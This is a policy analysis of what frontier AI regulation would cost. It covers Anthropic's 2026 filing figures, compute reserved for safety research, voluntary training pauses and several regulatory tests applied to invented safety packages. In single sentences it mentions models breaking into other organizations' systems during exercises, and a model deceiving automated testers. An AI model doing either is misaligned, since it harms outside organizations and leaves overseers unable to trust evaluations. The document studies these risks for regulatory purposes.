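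Those totals are poor guides to a frontier AI law, which would cover a handful of companies instead of many thousands. The figures for nuclear plants are more useful. Nuclear plants pay more than other buyers for ordinary concrete and steel because suppliers have to meet extra quality-control requirements. That premium makes up 23% of what plants pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel. Protecting model weights against states could become expensive in the same way if much of the money goes to vetting people and inspecting equipment.

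Companies' compliance budgets leave out some of the costs of regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found that the EU's data protection regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit users got from apps by about a third. A regulator who added up only the developers' legal and technical bills would have missed these losses.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of the cost of one AI safeguard, enforcing the rules on who may use a model. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.24 billion revenue. Anthropic keeps earning money from these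 customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would cost it some of that sum.

The loss to society would be smaller than the $2 billion in revenue that Anthropic gave up. Anthropic would save the cost of serving these customers, and some of the revenue would go to rivals. An analyst might also refuse to count a criminal's benefit from using a model. But some of these customers may have broken only a commercial term, and cutting them off would do little for public safety. Depending on what the customers were doing, the real cost could therefore range from almost none of the $2 billion to almost all of it.

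### What developers earn and spend

Anthropic's finances have changed so quickly that a judgment about what it can afford goes out of date within months. The figures up to June 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and those for the third quarter from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026):

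| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million |
| January to June 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16,960 million | $567 million |

US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a share prospectus but not the interim ones, so the 2026 figures are probably unaudited.

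A regulator who wanted to apply OSHA's screen of 10% of profits would first have to decide whether Anthropic makes a profit. For the first half of 2026, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss was a non-cash accounting charge of $72.4 billion. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with the company's value. The screen can't be calculated from either loss, but 10% of the adjusted figure is $162 million for the six months, almost exactly 1% of revenue, which is OSHA's other screen.

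An operating loss is also weak evidence of what a developer could afford, because much of the spending is a choice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing in those six months for training, research and internal work, compared with $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. After paying for customer service computing, sales partners and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue. If it spent less on future models, it could be very profitable, at least until rivals with better models took its customers.

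The company also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised more than $100 billion from a share offering and a private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

But Anthropic has promised to spend even more, about $895 billion according to The Tech Portal, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. Revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. A company in this position could pay several billion dollars for safety measures without much trouble, but would find it much harder to stop growing.

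Less is known about OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an October Reuters report in which an unnamed source said that OpenAI's revenue had reached $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios had reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that the figure was already close to $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and they can't both be right unless they measure different things. A regulator applying an achievability test would need the power to demand audited accounts, because a 1% screen would give $500 million on the Reuters figure and $700 million on the Axios one.

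### Reserving computing power for safety

Several proposals would set aside part of a developer's computing power for safety research. Gan cites two precedents. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent systems under control. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

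The wording of such a pledge matters when computing power grows this fast. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A pledge of a fifth of its 2025 spending would have come to about 5% of its spending a year later.

A fifth of computing spending at the 2026 level would have been $1.8 billion for the six months, and a third of the spending on computing for training, research and internal use would have been about $2 billion. Each is 11% or 12% of revenue, far above OSHA's 1% screen. The share would have been much higher a year earlier. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and a fifth of that is nearly a third of the year's revenue.

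These percentages treat the reserved computing as an extra expense. A developer that diverted computing it already had would spend no more cash, but would have less computing for other uses. Paying customers use at most 27% of Anthropic's computing, so taking a fifth of the total entirely from them would mean withdrawing about three-quarters of their service. Revenue might fall by around $12 billion in six months. Taking the same amount from training and research would cut the computing for that work by about 30%. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of computing, so progress would slow by only about 16%.

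Gan asks whether customers lose less when the computing for safety measures is taken from their service or from capability research (work on making models more powerful). The first reduces the service they get today, and the second delays better models. In his model, customers lose less if the computing comes from capability research once that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing, even if customers could use all the computing freed when the research ends. He cites the 2026 accounts of one developer, evidently Anthropic, which show that at least 73% of its computing was used for something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that the computing should come from capability research.

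A small error could reverse that conclusion. The 73% includes free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Without that, Tom's Hardware's estimate for training, research and internal use is at least 66%, which is only just above the threshold and still includes whatever Anthropic already spends on safety research. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and some genuine safety research also makes models more capable.

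In Gan's main case, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid development, or about 2.1 months' worth. That loss is moderate if safety research works as well as he assumes, but if it doesn't, customers lose the same amount and get little protection.

Developers have another reason to do too little of this research on their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to competitors. If five developers each spend $1 billion solving the same problem, the industry spends $5 billion on work that needed to be done only once. Requiring developers to share their results would lower the cost of meeting any standard, but would also reduce the reward for being first.

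### What the pauses of 2026 show about cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives regulators a little evidence on whether companies can survive a delay. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models. Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models had broken into other organizations' systems during exercises. It also delayed the start of training for an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express.

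Neither company came close to failing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, and investors paid $83 a share in November, above the range the company had first set. In October OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These figures would make it hard for a developer to argue that a delay of a few weeks would bankrupt it.

But they don't show that the pauses were cheap. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss in the third, but those totals can't be used to work out how much of the change came from its safety decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower growth he sees in the third quarter partly on some unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Most of the cost of delaying a model also comes later, when the developer would have been selling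 it, and in the meantime customers kept paying for the models they already had.

The companies chose the timing and length of these pauses themselves, and presumably chose ones their businesses could withstand. A law might impose a delay at a much worse moment, such as just before a developer had to raise money. But a compulsory delay would also bind a developer's domestic rivals, so each would probably lose fewer customers than in a voluntary pause of the same length. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that anything further has to apply across the industry.

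Companies also have reason to describe these costs differently to investors and regulators. In Mowshowitz's view, the prospectus understates the costs Anthropic would accept for safety, as one would expect in a document written for people buying shares. The company might stress those costs to a regulator. The prospectus does warn that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken Anthropic's competitive position, so a regulator could at least compare that warning with what the company tells it.

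All this supports delays of weeks, perhaps a few months. A halt of a year or more is different because of Anthropic's contracts for computing power. The company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the machines, though it can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027. A ban on training would free machines to serve customers, who the company says want more computing than it has. That would offset some of the loss at first, but it might not for long, because prices tend to fall as models age and the prospectus warns, in a passage Gan cites, that leased equipment may turn out to be poorly suited to the company's needs.

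### Whether automation will make compliance cheaper

In a paper published by the Institute for Law and AI in January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier argue that many of these costs will fall because AI will do the work. They expect AI agents to search other models for weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for security incidents, write legally required reports and answer regulators' questions. A given level of safety should therefore cost less as the technology improves. The two agree on this even though they describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulating AI.

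They don't expect all costs to disappear. Software agents can't guard a building, some tests need people, and no machine can shorten a legal waiting period of six months. For example, extending the six-week testing period discussed earlier to 26 weeks would delay another $400 million of benefits to the public and avoid only $60 million of harm, so the longer period would fail a cost-benefit test even if the tests themselves were free.

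Their main proposal is to write the expected saving into the law. A requirement would take effect only once the government found that a tool could automate compliance at an acceptable price. In their example, the Secretary of Commerce would look for a system that can determine whether a model falls under the law, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per model. The law would apply a month after the Secretary found that such a system existed. Small developers could then be sure of never facing a large bill, and software companies would have a reason to build the tool.

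If a law takes effect only once compliance is cheap, it may start too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools that lower the cost. A cost-benefit test would require an expensive measure as soon as its benefits exceeded its cost. Under that test, if evaluating a model by hand costs $2 million and avoids $20 million of expected harm, the regulator should require it now and switch to the $10,000 automated version later.

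Automated tests for catastrophic risks are also hard to trust, because a model that has learned to deceive its testers might deceive an automated tester too, especially if the same developer built both in the same way. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that someone could use an automated test for biological weapons skills to train a model in those skills. Their forecast is plausible for paperwork and routine testing, but the strictest proposals would also require physical security, staff vetting and time, which are probably the expensive part.

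If compliance became cheaper, more safeguards would pass a cost-benefit test, and fewer would exceed what an industry can afford. A risk ceiling would stay the same, but developers could meet it more easily.

### A safety package under each test

There are no reliable prices for real measures, so this comparison of the tests uses invented ones. Suppose that frontier developers together earn $200 billion a year, somewhat more than Anthropic and OpenAI appear to earn together now. The catastrophe would kill one million people, and the regulator values each death at $13 million, a little below the current American figure, so the loss is $13 trillion. Under ALARP, a developer may refuse a safeguard only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. The risk ceiling is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year.

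Suppose a package of tests, audits and better security would cost the industry $3 billion a year and halve the risk. Whether the government should require it depends on how large the risk is without it.

If the package cuts the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected benefit is 0.05% of $13 trillion, or $6.5 billion. That exceeds the cost by $3.5 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test and therefore ALARP too. An achievability test would very probably require it as well. The cost is 1.5% of the industry's revenue, which is above OSHA's screen and would lead to a closer look, but few industries would collapse from a cost of that size. The ceiling would require further measures, because the remaining risk is five times the limit.

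If the same package cuts the yearly risk from 0.01% to 0.005%, its expected benefit is only $0.65 billion, so a cost-benefit test rejects it. An achievability test still requires it if the regulator can show that the original risk was significant, because the industry can afford it just as easily as before. ALARP also requires it, because the cost is 4.6 times the benefit, below the limit of ten. The risk ceiling does not require it, because the risk is already within the ceiling.

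The package breaks even under a cost-benefit test when it reduces the yearly risk by 0.023 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 4,300. Under ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10, a tenth of that reduction is enough. For the smaller risk, however, the developers could refuse the package if the factor were 2, which is HSE's starting point for low risks to the public.

The industry's revenue affects only the achievability test. If developers earned $20 billion a year instead of $200 billion, the package would cost 15% of their revenue, and a regulator might decide that they couldn't afford it, even given the larger risk. The cost-benefit result would stay the same. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, so a regulator using the achievability test could reject a safeguard one year and require it the next with no change in the danger.

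How the cost is divided among developers also matters. If the package cost each of five developers $600 million a year regardless of size, it would take less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace but 30% of the revenue of a rival with $2 billion in annual revenue. If that rival failed, that might be enough to make the package unachievable.

### A halt under each test

Suppose instead that the yearly risk is 2%, and that a one-year halt to training new models would lower it to 1%. The halt would cost developers $80 billion in lost profit and in payments for machines they couldn't use. Its expected benefit is 1% of $13 trillion, or $130 billion, so a cost-benefit test that counted only the developers' losses would require the halt.

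An achievability test might not require the measure, because it would cost 40% of the industry's revenue. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could probably survive the year, but one that depended on new investment might not. The regulator would have to forecast which companies would survive and whether enough would remain.

A halt would also cost users the value of better models above the price they would have paid for them. If that came to $60 billion, the total cost would be $140 billion and the halt would fail the cost-benefit test by $10 billion. The halt would fail if users' losses exceeded $50 billion, and nobody could estimate those losses accurately enough to be sure whether they would.

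| | Package, risk falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | Package, risk falls from 0.01% to 0.005% | Halt, counting developers' losses | Halt, counting users' losses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 billion | $3 billion | $80 billion | $140 billion |
| Expected benefit | $6.5 billion | $0.65 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Cost-benefit test | Required | Rejected | Required | Rejected |
| Achievability test | Required | Required | Perhaps not required | Perhaps not required |
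| ALARP, with a factor of 10 | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ceiling of 0.01% | Required, and not enough | Not required | Required, and not enough | Required, and not enough |

ALARP requires the halt by a wide margin. HSE would leave out the users' losses, but including them would make no difference, because the limit is ten times $130 billion, or $1.3 trillion. With a factor of ten, the rule would require almost any measure against a large catastrophic risk, so a government that adopted it for AI would be deciding in advance to accept enormous costs.

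Even the halt would leave a 1% risk, which is 100 times the ceiling. If that risk came from models already in use, the regulator would have to withdraw them as well. If it came from developers abroad, no domestic law could bring it below the ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk would lead to yet another result. It applies to each model separately, but the whole industry can serve as an illustration. A 2% yearly chance of losing $13 trillion is an expected loss of $260 billion. Users pay $200 billion for AI, so they presumably value it at that much or more. If they value it at more than $260 billion, the industry passes and nobody has to halt, even though a halt that cost $80 billion would avoid $130 billion of harm. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is only $13 billion, so the industry would pass even without the safety package.

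### How easily the answers change

An official could make the halt pass or fail the cost-benefit test using assumptions that most experts would call reasonable. At the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million per life, the expected benefit rises to $142 billion, and the halt passes again with users' losses included. If instead a quarter of the reduction in risk disappears because dangerous work moves abroad, the benefit falls to $97.5 billion and the halt fails.

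The 2003 circular's focus on Americans would change the results even more. If the million deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, an agency following the circular would count only about 42,000 of them in its main total. It would value the halt at about $5 billion and the package, assuming the larger risk, at about $270 million, so both would fail the cost-benefit test. The achievability test and the ceiling avoid this problem because neither puts a value on the deaths.

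A shorter halt could pass the cost-benefit test even if a one-year halt fails it. Suppose a six-month halt would cost developers and users a combined $70 billion and reduce the risk by 0.7 percentage points, because researchers would make the most useful discoveries early. The benefit would be $91 billion, which exceeds the cost by $21 billion.

The results for the safety package are more robust when the risk is 0.1%, because the benefit is more than twice the cost. The package would still pass with a somewhat lower value of life, or if it worked only half as well as expected, but it would fail if it worked only a third as well. Disagreements that large about the effectiveness of real measures would be quite ordinary.

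Neither a cost-benefit test nor an achievability test is always stricter. An achievability test requires more of a rich industry when the remaining danger is small, but a cost-benefit test can require more when the danger is large. A legislator who wants the stricter law would therefore need a rough estimate of how dangerous the models are before choosing a test, though many people hope an achievability test will let them avoid making that estimate.
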